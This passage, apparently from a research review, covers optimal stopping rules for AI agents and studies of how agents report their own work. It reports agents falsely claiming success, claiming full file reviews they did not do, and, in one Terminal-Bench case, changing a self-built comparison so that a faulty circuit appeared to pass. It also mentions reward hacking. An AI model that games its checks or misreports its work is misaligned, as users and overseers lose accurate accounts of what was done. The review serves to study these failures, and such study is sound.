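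The last assumption was that the agent learns nothing between attempts. Brown and colleagues kept attempts separate, but a coding agent normally reads the failed test and revises its work. This can raise *p*, because the failure may reveal a real mistake. It can also raise *a*, if the agent fits its code to the test and misses the wider problem. (An agent may even aim at the check deliberately, which is a form of reward hacking.)

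Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied such revisions on 449 software tasks, using tests written by a language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed these tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) were wrong according to the benchmark. The model then revised the other 220, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. Another 22 passed, of which 14 were wrong. Telling the model only whether it had passed, without showing it the test, still left 8 wrong out of 14.

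Some of that increase would probably have happened without any learning, because the remaining tasks were likely to be harder. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts on the same tasks, so their figures cannot separate the two causes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cautions that the study does not show that every kind of test-guided revision makes repairs worse. When the same loop used the benchmark's own hidden tests, only 13 of 223 accepted repairs were wrong, all because they broke something else in the program. That comparison favors the loop, since those hidden tests are also part of the benchmark's definition of a correct repair.

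### Choosing among the attempts

An agent can collect several answers and compare them instead of taking the first one that passes. The comparison may use information that a pass-or-fail check ignores. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of the eight was correct for 79.0%. Language models without access to the hidden tests then criticised the repairs, compared them in pairs, and chose a correct one for 76.4% of tasks. Selection worked much better here than the 2024 methods did on MATH, although the model in this study was usually right on its first attempt.

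The gain depended on the information the selector had. In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of repairs by a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, and gave the selector more information about the surrounding code. The selector then recovered 40% of the possible gain from choosing well, up from 24%. A selector can also do well in one subject and badly in another. Iyengar tested one that picks the answer with the highest combined score from many weaker checkers. On MATH-500, it chose a right answer for 86–93% of problems, compared with about 81% when language models accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it chose a right answer for about 43%, compared with 46–49% when relying on a single model's verdict.

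## Deciding when to stop

An agent that knew its success rate and the error rates of its check could work out in advance how many attempts to make. Agents usually know neither, so they have to decide after each attempt whether another is worth making. This is an optimal stopping problem, which Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes, *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, describe as choosing when to act, based on observations that arrive one at a time, to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost.

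Three classical stopping problems are relevant to agents: how long to collect evidence about one question, how many alternatives to examine before picking the best, and when to give up looking for something that may not exist.

### Enough evidence for a verdict

The field began with Abraham Wald's sequential analysis. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that Wald developed it for quality control. An inspector who always tests the same number of items may continue long after the result is clear. Under Wald's method, the inspector tests one item at a time and, after each, calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the observations are under one hypothesis than under another. The inspector stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower bound set in advance, because the evidence then favours one hypothesis strongly enough.

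Suppose an agent can repeatedly ask a checker whether a result is right, and each verdict is correct 70% of the time. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the result is right by 7/3, and each rejection divides them by 7/3. If the odds start even and the agent wants to be 95% sure, a formula in Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, gives the lead that one verdict needs over the other:

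log(0.95/0.05) / log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 3.5.

The agent should therefore stop when one verdict leads by four, whether the count is 4–0 or 14–10. This takes about nine queries on average and gives the right verdict about 97% of the time. A majority vote with a fixed number of queries would need 19 to be as accurate.

The rule works only if the agent knows the 70% figure and the verdicts are independent. If the verdicts share a mistake, as those on mathematics answers often did in Iyengar's data, the agent can satisfy the rule after four queries and still be confidently wrong.

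### The best of several alternatives

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher facing several closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward. The searcher must pay to open a box and see its reward. They can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation value *z*. This is the reward in hand at which opening the box would only just be worthwhile. If *x* is the box's uncertain reward and E denotes an average over the possibilities, *z* solves

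cost of opening = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average improvement on *z* from opening the box. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but will otherwise save nothing. Without the delays and interest that Weitzman also includes, alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140. The department should therefore develop omega first, even though alpha alone has a higher expected net saving (62.5 against 28). It can then skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop it if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth 78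 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

The rule assumes that opening a box reveals its reward and that rewards are independent, so one box gives no information about another. An agent could develop two explanations of a scientific anomaly and still not know which was better, so it would have done the work of opening both boxes without learning their rewards. Weitzman warned that the rule does not extend easily to problems with different assumptions.

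### Searching for something that may not be there

If every box offers the same prize, Weitzman's rule is to look next wherever the chance of success per dollar is highest. This was already a well-known rule for finding a hidden object. In Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, the searcher may overlook the object even when looking in the right place, and may give up at any time. Ross proved that the searcher should not stop while, for any location,

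detection chance × chance the object is there × reward > cost of a look.

Milton Chew studied a version of the search problem in which the object might be somewhere the searcher cannot look, which covers the case where it does not exist. Chew's searcher incurs a penalty for giving up, and Ross later showed that this is equivalent to receiving a reward for success.

Suppose an agent is checking a program for one particular flaw. The chance that the flaw exists is 0.5, a pass over the code detects an existing flaw with chance 0.3, a find is worth $1,000, and a pass costs $50. By Bayes' rule, after *n* independent passes that find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

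0.5 × 0.7^*n* / (0.5 × 0.7^*n* + 0.5).

The table also shows what happens if the detection chance is really 0.1.

| Empty passes | Chance of a flaw (detection 0.3) | Value of next pass | Chance of a flaw (detection 0.1) | Value of next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $150 | 50% | $50 |
| 1 | 41% | $124 | 47% | $47 |
| 2 | 33% | $99 | 45% | $45 |
| 3 | 26% | $77 | 42% | $42 |
| 4 | 19% | $58 | 40% | $40 |
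| 5 | 14% | $43 | 37% | $37 |

If a pass has a 0.3 chance of detecting a flaw that is present, another pass is worthwhile as long as the chance of a flaw is above 50/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 17%. After four passes that find nothing, the chance is 19%, so the agent should make a fifth. If the fifth also finds nothing, the chance falls to 14% and the agent should stop, because each further pass that found nothing would make the next one worth less.

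If the true detection chance is 0.1, five empty passes still leave a 37% chance of a flaw. Stopping is right here too, since even the first pass would only have broken even. But the agent would be stopping because it is bad at finding the flaw, so anyone who took the search as evidence of safety would be misled. Similarly, a client whose penetration test finds nothing can't tell from that result alone whether the system is secure or the testers missed a flaw.

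When there are several places to look, a search can be worthwhile even if no single look is. In another of Ross's examples, a look costs 50 and finding the object is worth 100. The object is in box A with chance 0.4, where a look always finds it, or in box B with chance 0.6, where a look finds it 65% of the time. A first look is worth 40 on average in A and 39 in B, both less than the look costs. But if A is empty, the object must be in B, where a look is now worth 65. Looking once in A and then, if needed, repeatedly in B until the object turns up gains nearly 4 on average after costs. Ross used the example to show that planning only two looks ahead can make a searcher stop too soon. Chew later found, in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, that under a limit on the penalty for giving up, planning as many looks ahead as there are locations is enough.

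### How many bugs to leave in

Software testers usually expect to find many bugs and know that they won't find them all. In 1988 Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows worked out a rule for how long to test a program before releasing it, given that testing costs money but bugs cost more to fix after release. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note with the same title as their paper, explains the rule with an example.

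Let *f* be the cost of a day's testing, *s* the saving from catching a bug before release, and μ the rate at which testers find any given bug. In the simplest version, the time to find each bug follows an exponential distribution. Testers should stop on day *t* if the number of bugs found so far is no more than

(*f*/*s*) × (e^(μ*t*) − 1)/μ.

The expected number of bugs left is then *f*/(*s*μ).

The example simulates a project with 1,250 bugs, in which catching one early saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. With μ estimated at 0.019, the rule is to stop testing after 82 days, when 989 bugs have been found and an estimated 261 remain, which is the true number. By then the testers are finding about five bugs a day, so another day would save only about as much as it costs. If each early catch saved the cost of a full day, testing would continue under the same formula until about day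 166 and leave about 52 bugs.

The estimate is so accurate partly because the simulated bugs followed the rule's assumptions. In real projects, fixing one bug often creates others, and testers may not know how quickly they find bugs. Dalal and Mallows (1990) acknowledged that their exact rule requires knowing this rate and went on to study cases where it is unknown. Their rule also uses the number of bugs found, so testers need a way to recognize a bug.

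### Good–Turing and residual risk

A fuzzer tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs and can run forever. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives one simple stopping policy as an example: stop when the fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new code branches in 15 minutes. This limits the time spent but gives no estimate of the remaining risk. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) reported that practitioners were asking what assurance they get from a campaign that finds no bugs.

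Böhme's approach in *STADS* (2018) comes from ecology. If an ecologist's traps keep catching new species, there are probably more to find. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path that an input takes through the program. Residual risk here means the chance that the next input will reveal a bug, which is narrower than its meaning in the search example. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that this chance is no greater than the chance that the next input will reach new code.

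To estimate the chance of something new, testers can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, gives the formula from Good's 1953 paper:

chance that the next input is of a new species ≈ *n*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *n*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why this works, pick one of the past inputs at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input took the same path, and *n*₁ of the *n* inputs meet that condition. If a million inputs have produced 20 paths seen only once, the estimate is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

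A simpler method is to count how many inputs the latest discovery took and assume that the next will take about as many. *STADS* found this unreliable, even with the median count from the latest 11 discoveries.

If the campaign has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. Even at a risk of 1 in 50,000 per input, an attacker who tries another million inputs has many chances to expose an error. The bound also assumes that an input exposing an error would register as something new, so it doesn't account for a wrong number from a path the fuzzer has already covered.

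The estimate can be wrong in either direction. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs which ones to try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the campaign, so past frequencies can understate it. The 2026 analysis found that counting pieces of code as if they were independent can greatly overstate the risk. A statement inside a branch runs only when the program takes that branch, so one discovery can be counted as several. Testers may then keep running a campaign that has little left to find.

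### What changes without an oracle

In Ross's search, the searcher stops on finding the object and always recognizes it. An agent that reads code without running it may only suspect that it has found a flaw. Suppose that, in the worked example, a pass that doesn't find the real flaw has a 10% chance of reporting a false one. By the precision formula, a report is real 64% of the time on the first pass but only 38% of the time on the fifth, after four empty passes. Under plain retrying, precision stayed constant because the chance of success did. Here, each empty pass is evidence that there is nothing to find, so later reports are less likely to be real. An agent that treats any report as a find will often stop because of a false one.

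The detection chance is also hard to learn without an oracle. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982) studied searches with a sensor whose ability is uncertain, and Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, let the chance of overlooking the object vary randomly. In the example, if detection chances of 0.3 and 0.1 seem equally likely at first, the agent should stop after four empty passes, when the chance of a flaw is still 31%. By then, if the flaw exists, the probability that the detection chance is only 0.1 has risen from 50% to 73%, so the agent also has reason to doubt its own ability.

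That calculation still needs a sensible range for the chance that the agent detects a flaw. Someone could plant flaws in similar programs and count how many the agent finds, but real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Blind spots shared between passes do more damage. Suppose the agent always spots 30% of such flaws and never spots the other 70%. A single pass still has a detection chance of 0.3, and after one empty pass the chance of a flaw is 41%. It stays at 41% however many passes follow, because an agent that missed the flaw once will always miss it. Someone who assumed the passes were independent would put it at 14% after five, and would have wasted $200 on the last four. Real agents are probably somewhere between these extremes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even programs written by different people failed on the same inputs, and there is less reason for repeated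 passes by one model to differ.

### Stopping when answers agree

Recent stopping rules for language models replace the missing oracle with another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers. A system can ask a model the same question several times and submit the most common answer. Huang and colleagues extended Wald's test to decide when to stop asking. Their rule tracks only how many times the model has given the leading answer, the runner-up and all other answers combined. They proved that tracking more detail saves no samples as the required confidence approaches 100%, provided the system knows how often the model gives its most common answer, its second most common, and so on.

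The stopping rule was tested by resampling recorded answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The system learned typical patterns of agreement from 70% of the questions and applied the rule to the rest. With a confidence target of 99%, it needed an average of 6.2 answers per question from Qwen-2.5-72B, compared with 8.0 for an existing adaptive method. The target applies only to identifying the model's most common answer, which the system did 99.5% of the time. That answer can be wrong, and the answer the system submitted was correct only 88.1% of the time.

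At a target of 95%, the system stopped after one answer to each question, because this model's answers varied so little that a single answer was usually the most common one. Accuracy was 86.3%. Agreement is easy to measure for questions with short answers, but *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to measure when many different answers could be valid.

### Stopping when the score is good enough

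BEACON scores answers with a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between answers to estimate their quality. The problem resembles Weitzman's with identical boxes, except that BEACON isn't given the distribution of rewards and has to estimate it as it draws answers. It draws three answers, estimates the average and spread of their scores, and continues while the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed penalty per answer.

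Wan and colleagues compared this method with always drawing 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The method used far fewer answers, with a small loss of accuracy. Across three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 answers, compared with 55.2% with 32 answers and 43.0% with one. The weaker LLaMA-3.2-3B needed an average of 15.8 answers to reach 32.8%, compared with 33.4% with 32.

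BEACON also tends to stop when the scores are uniformly low, since more sampling is unlikely to help, so a user cannot take stopping as a sign of success. Wan and colleagues prove that its rule is optimal with respect to the score, but they assume independent samples and acknowledge that a badly calibrated reward model could lead to poor stopping decisions.

### Stopping when a measurement is precise enough

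Evaluators who have a grader face an easier problem, because they can score every attempt and need to decide only when they have enough scores. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, built a tool called optstop for this purpose. It estimates the model's performance and a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and stops when that range is narrow enough.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. The evaluations ran to the end while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the resulting scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool decides when to stop based on the precision of the estimate, which doesn't indicate whether any particular attempt succeeded. The grader has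 already determined that.

When successes are rare, a run of failures can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine settings had performance that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

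### Stopping before a repair does harm

Many agents ask a verifier to check an answer and then try to repair it if the verifier objects. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied what happens when both steps are unreliable. Let *b* be the chance that the current answer is right, *u* the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected gain from another repair is

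(1 − *b*)*u* − *bd*,

so the agent should stop once *b* reaches *u*/(*u* + *d*). In the experiments this threshold ranged from 29% to 95%, so no single level of confidence would work everywhere.

Their method, VRR-Stop, estimates *b* from eight verifier votes on each version of the answer. It uses these votes as a proxy for success and weights them by estimates of the verifier's false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r*. A simpler fallback, VRR-Guard, keeps the existing answer unless a new one gets at least five more votes. The table shows the share of correct final answers in three settings with grade-school mathematics problems. The stress tests used deliberately mismatched prompts, and the last row uses a different model from the first two.

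| Setting | 1 − *a* − *r* | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Stress test | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Stress test, very weak verifier | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the ordinary stress test, VRR-Stop avoided nearly all the damage from repeated repairs, but its advantage over making no repairs was too small to distinguish from chance. Constant repair can do harm even when the verifier is good. In another test with a much stronger verifier (1 − *a* − *r* = 0.805), five compulsory repairs cut the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%.

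VRR-Stop failed in the last row because the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, which made its error rates nearly impossible to estimate from the votes. VRR-Stop estimated that the verifier rejected about 8% of right answers, but it actually rejected 61%. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of mistakes and kept repairing answers that were already right.

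VRR-Stop can estimate the verifier's error rates without an answer key, but it learns *u* and *d* from up to 300 repairs whose results a grader has labelled. An agent on an open-ended task would have to use values from tasks with known answers, where repairs may work better or worse. Choosing between VRR-Stop and VRR-Guard also requires labelled answers, because the test for a useless verifier compares how often the verifier accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones.

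## What agents report about their own work

An agent usually writes a final report when it stops. On an open-ended task, the user may have little else to judge the work by, and people who delegate long tasks often read the report without following the agent's steps. The report can be inaccurate even if the agent has a good rule for deciding when to stop.

### Four kinds of report

Suppose a user asks an agent to read ten files and find out why a payment system rejects valid cards. If the agent names the wrong cause and says the problem is solved, that is a false success. If it says it read all ten files but its record lists only seven, it is overclaiming, even if it named the right cause. An agent can also miss a success if it finds the cause but reports failure or keeps working until its budget runs out. It can also admit failure by saying that it did not find the cause or that three files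 remain unread.

The right denominator depends on which kind of report is being measured. The share of failed runs that end in a claim of success shows how an agent reports its failures. A user doesn't know which runs failed, so the share of success claims that are false is more useful to them. Dividing false success claims by all runs mixes honesty with skill, because an agent that rarely fails has few chances to make them. The denominator should be successful runs for missed successes, failed runs for admissions of failure, and runs in which the agent left some of the work undone for overclaiming.

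An agent's report is also a kind of check on its work. Claiming success after a failed run is a false acceptance, and failing to claim it after a successful run is a false rejection.

### Robots that declare success

Robot tasks suit this kind of measurement because evaluators can compare the agent's report with the physical result. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 30 simulated robot-arm tasks to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Code claimed success in 94.6% of runs, and 26.0% of those claims were false. It succeeded in about 70% of all runs and 74% of those where it claimed success, so a user who knew its average success rate would have learned little from the claim. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

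The agents often already had evidence of the failure. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a separate model only the last images that the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false. For Codex, the separate model was the same one the agent used, but without the history of the run. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

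Checking each grasp and placement did not help much. When the robot interface reported failed actions to Claude Code, the share of failed runs with a false claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Each condition had 60 runs, of which 16 failed, so the difference is one run. A robot can also carry out each action correctly and still not complete the task.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent was supposed to end each run by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden grader determined whether it had. The table covers the three strongest combinations of model and harness, with 75 runs each.

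| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful runs** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Reported failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Made no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed runs** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

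Claims of success were more informative here. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of all its runs and in 95% of those where it claimed success. For Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness, the figures were 49% and 73%. When Claude Opus 5 reported an outcome for a failed run, it falsely claimed success 48% of the time, both in that harness and in Claude Code. It claimed success in a smaller share of all failed runs in Claude Code (27%, compared with 34%) because more of them hit a limit on time or tool calls before it could report an outcome.

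GPT-6 Astra in Codex claimed success in 15% of its failed runs in this study and 70.9% in RUIBench. The two studies used different tasks, robots and ways of ending a run, and neither tested which difference mattered. The rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often the same agent will falsely claim success on other work.

Missed successes were rare in CodeActionBench but common in *Done, But Not Sure*. Its simulated household agents saw only a first-person camera view and got no message saying whether an action had worked. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each completed about 40% of episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed the work and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but made no report in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further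 movements around the house. When models reported correctly, they took at most two steps on average after reaching the goal, so the agents that kept moving were probably not just being careful.

Other models had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, both now superseded, made false reports in 69.9% and 54.0% of all episodes. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The researchers then told the agents whenever a path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points.

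### Claiming work that was not done

An agent reviewing a set of files could tell from its own record whether it opened every file, although whether it found every problem is an open-ended question.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark for overclaiming by agents. Its five jobs include a security audit of a billing service, a review of mathematical proofs and a check on whether a payments service is ready for release. Each prompt asks the agent to review a set of files and say how it scoped the review. The files fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

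A program went through the record of each run and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. A language model then compared the final report with the list of covered files. Twelve models made 1,140 runs between them, with these results:

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
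| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Agent falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or doesn't mention the unopened files, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended with such a report. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would greatly understate how often some models' reports were misleading. Grok-4.6's reports falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in another 65.9%.

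Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. This ratio is rough because it pools five jobs whose defects were not equally easy to find. Most of the difference came from material the agents had not read. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and almost none of the others. Agents that admitted they had not read everything missed even more defects, but they had warned the user.

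The test for coverage was lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that counted as covering every file read less than half of the lines. However, Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work.

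In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents. Delegation increased the number of files read, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

### Passing a check of one's own making

An agent that has no success check can build one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read all 45 failed runs of the model Kimi K3, used in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of those runs, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test program. The hidden grader failed the work on exactly those points.

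One task was to design the circuits of an 8-bit games console so that its simulated video output matched a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent had a test program for the console to run, but not the reference picture. It therefore wrote its own software model of the console, compared the model with the circuit design, and counted the pixels that differed between their outputs.

Comparing the circuit's output with its own model at first helped the agent find real faults and cut the mismatch to less than a hundredth of its original size. The agent then changed the comparison instead of fixing the remaining fault. It kept the circuit's output at frame 40, advanced its own model to frame 60, and got a mismatch of zero, which it took as proof that the picture was exact. When the harness prompted it to recheck every requirement, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison and reached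 the same conclusion. The grader found that 123 of the 61,440 pixels (0.2%) were wrong, and the task required an exact match.

A mismatch of zero could have been good evidence about the circuit. In a different harness, the same model also had to build its own check. It reduced the mismatch to zero by removing the fault, and it passed every test. In the failed run, the agent had chosen the pair of frames that agreed, so their agreement was weak evidence about the circuit.

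The request to check again appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely. This fits an older finding in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the models of the time corrected their reasoning poorly without outside feedback and usually became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

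Agents now receive error messages and test results throughout a run, and they use this outside feedback well. In ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, Li and colleagues found that agents usually responded to a sign of failure by diagnosing the problem or patching it, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. Models can also recognise many of their own failures if they start afresh, as the robot study found with Codex. Repair guided only by a model's own verdicts helps in some settings, but Wu and colleagues found that it did serious damage in others. At the end of an open-ended run, the agent still has to judge the whole result without an outside answer to check it against, much as in the situation that Huang and colleagues studied.

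### Why real coding sessions give a lower figure

These benchmark figures are high compared with a count from ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions shared with developers' consent, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A language model judged whether the agent had oversold its results. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

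Much of the gap comes from the narrow definition of "severe". The judge's instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reserve the word for flagrant behaviour or serious consequences, such as inventing test results or putting untested code into live use. Honest mistakes are excluded, as are cases where the record leaves any doubt. In one example, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working" although it could not see the page. The judge counted that as overselling, but not as severe. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. These choices keep false alarms low but miss some real cases.

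*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same SWE-chat collection but got a very different figure. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by hand against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. The two studies sampled different sessions, but the main difference is that Yang and colleagues counted any report with such a claim, however minor.

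The unfaithful reports often described real work. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Yang and colleagues also found that when a user objected and the agent conceded the point, resolving the issue took a median of three more messages from the user.

A third figure comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, including SWE-chat. Inaccurate reports accounted for 22.6% of the problems that developers visibly objected to. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong, and it leaves out inaccurate reports that nobody challenged. About 3,600 complaints concerned inaccurate reports, so at most 18% of sessions included such a complaint. Tang and colleagues also found that developers ran into fewer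 problems over time, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

The denominators explain much of the remaining difference. The 80.4% from OverclaimBench applies only to incomplete reviews. Misleading reports occurred in 54.6% of all runs, which is closer to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found in real use. Many real sessions are also easier to report on correctly, because users often follow the work and step in, and coding tasks often come with tests. The low figure from Transluce is good evidence that flagrant deception is uncommon in everyday coding, but much weaker evidence about whether a user can rely on a report of long, unsupervised work, such as a security review.

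### Three explanations

Missing information explains little of the evidence. Harnesses sometimes compress the history of a long run, and an agent could lose track of its work if the summary dropped an unfinished item. But openJiuwen compressed the history in only one of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, and that summary kept the measured scores and a clear point from which to resume. In OverclaimBench, the files were small enough to fit in the context window. Agents may instead make poor use of information they have, which would fit the finding that a fresh model often noticed failures in images the agent had already received.

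Li and colleagues give more weight to the lack of a criterion. Their agents never saw the grader's standard, so each had to invent its own and then vouch for the result. This explanation fits the games console case well but not overclaiming, because an agent that opened seven of ten files can say so without an outside standard. It also doesn't account for the many robot failures that were visible in the last few images.

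The remaining explanation is training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader reads only the final report, it may score a confident claim of complete work higher than an honest account of partial work. Training could teach a model to overclaim even if no grader were ever fooled. On easy tasks, a model may always do the work it reports, so the reward doesn't distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears later, on tasks that take much longer to do but are just as easy to report as complete.

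Ryan Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that very difficult or hard-to-check tasks and long unsupervised runs probably make it more common and more visible. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is what we would expect if the training explanation is right.

OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps training on impossible tasks did not make the models honest about tedious ones, or perhaps later training undid its effect. Smyth and colleagues did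 not train any models, so their results cannot show whether graders caused the misleading reports.

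## Checks that read the transcript and checks that look at the world

If an agent's own report is unreliable, a natural remedy is to have a second model read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. For such a judge to replace a missing oracle, three things must be true. The record has to contain the evidence that settles the matter, and the judge has to weigh that evidence well. The judge's mistakes must also differ from the agent's, since a judge that is fooled whenever the agent is fooled adds nothing. (Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had this problem when they failed on the same inputs.)

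The alternative is a check that looks at the world, for example by querying the database or counting the sales.

### Judging customer-service runs

Advani tested transcript judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the required state.

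The study covers 9,876 public runs by eight models. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a hand check of 200 matched this sorting 91.5% of the time.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

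The paper's text gives slightly different figures for airline and retail in places. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

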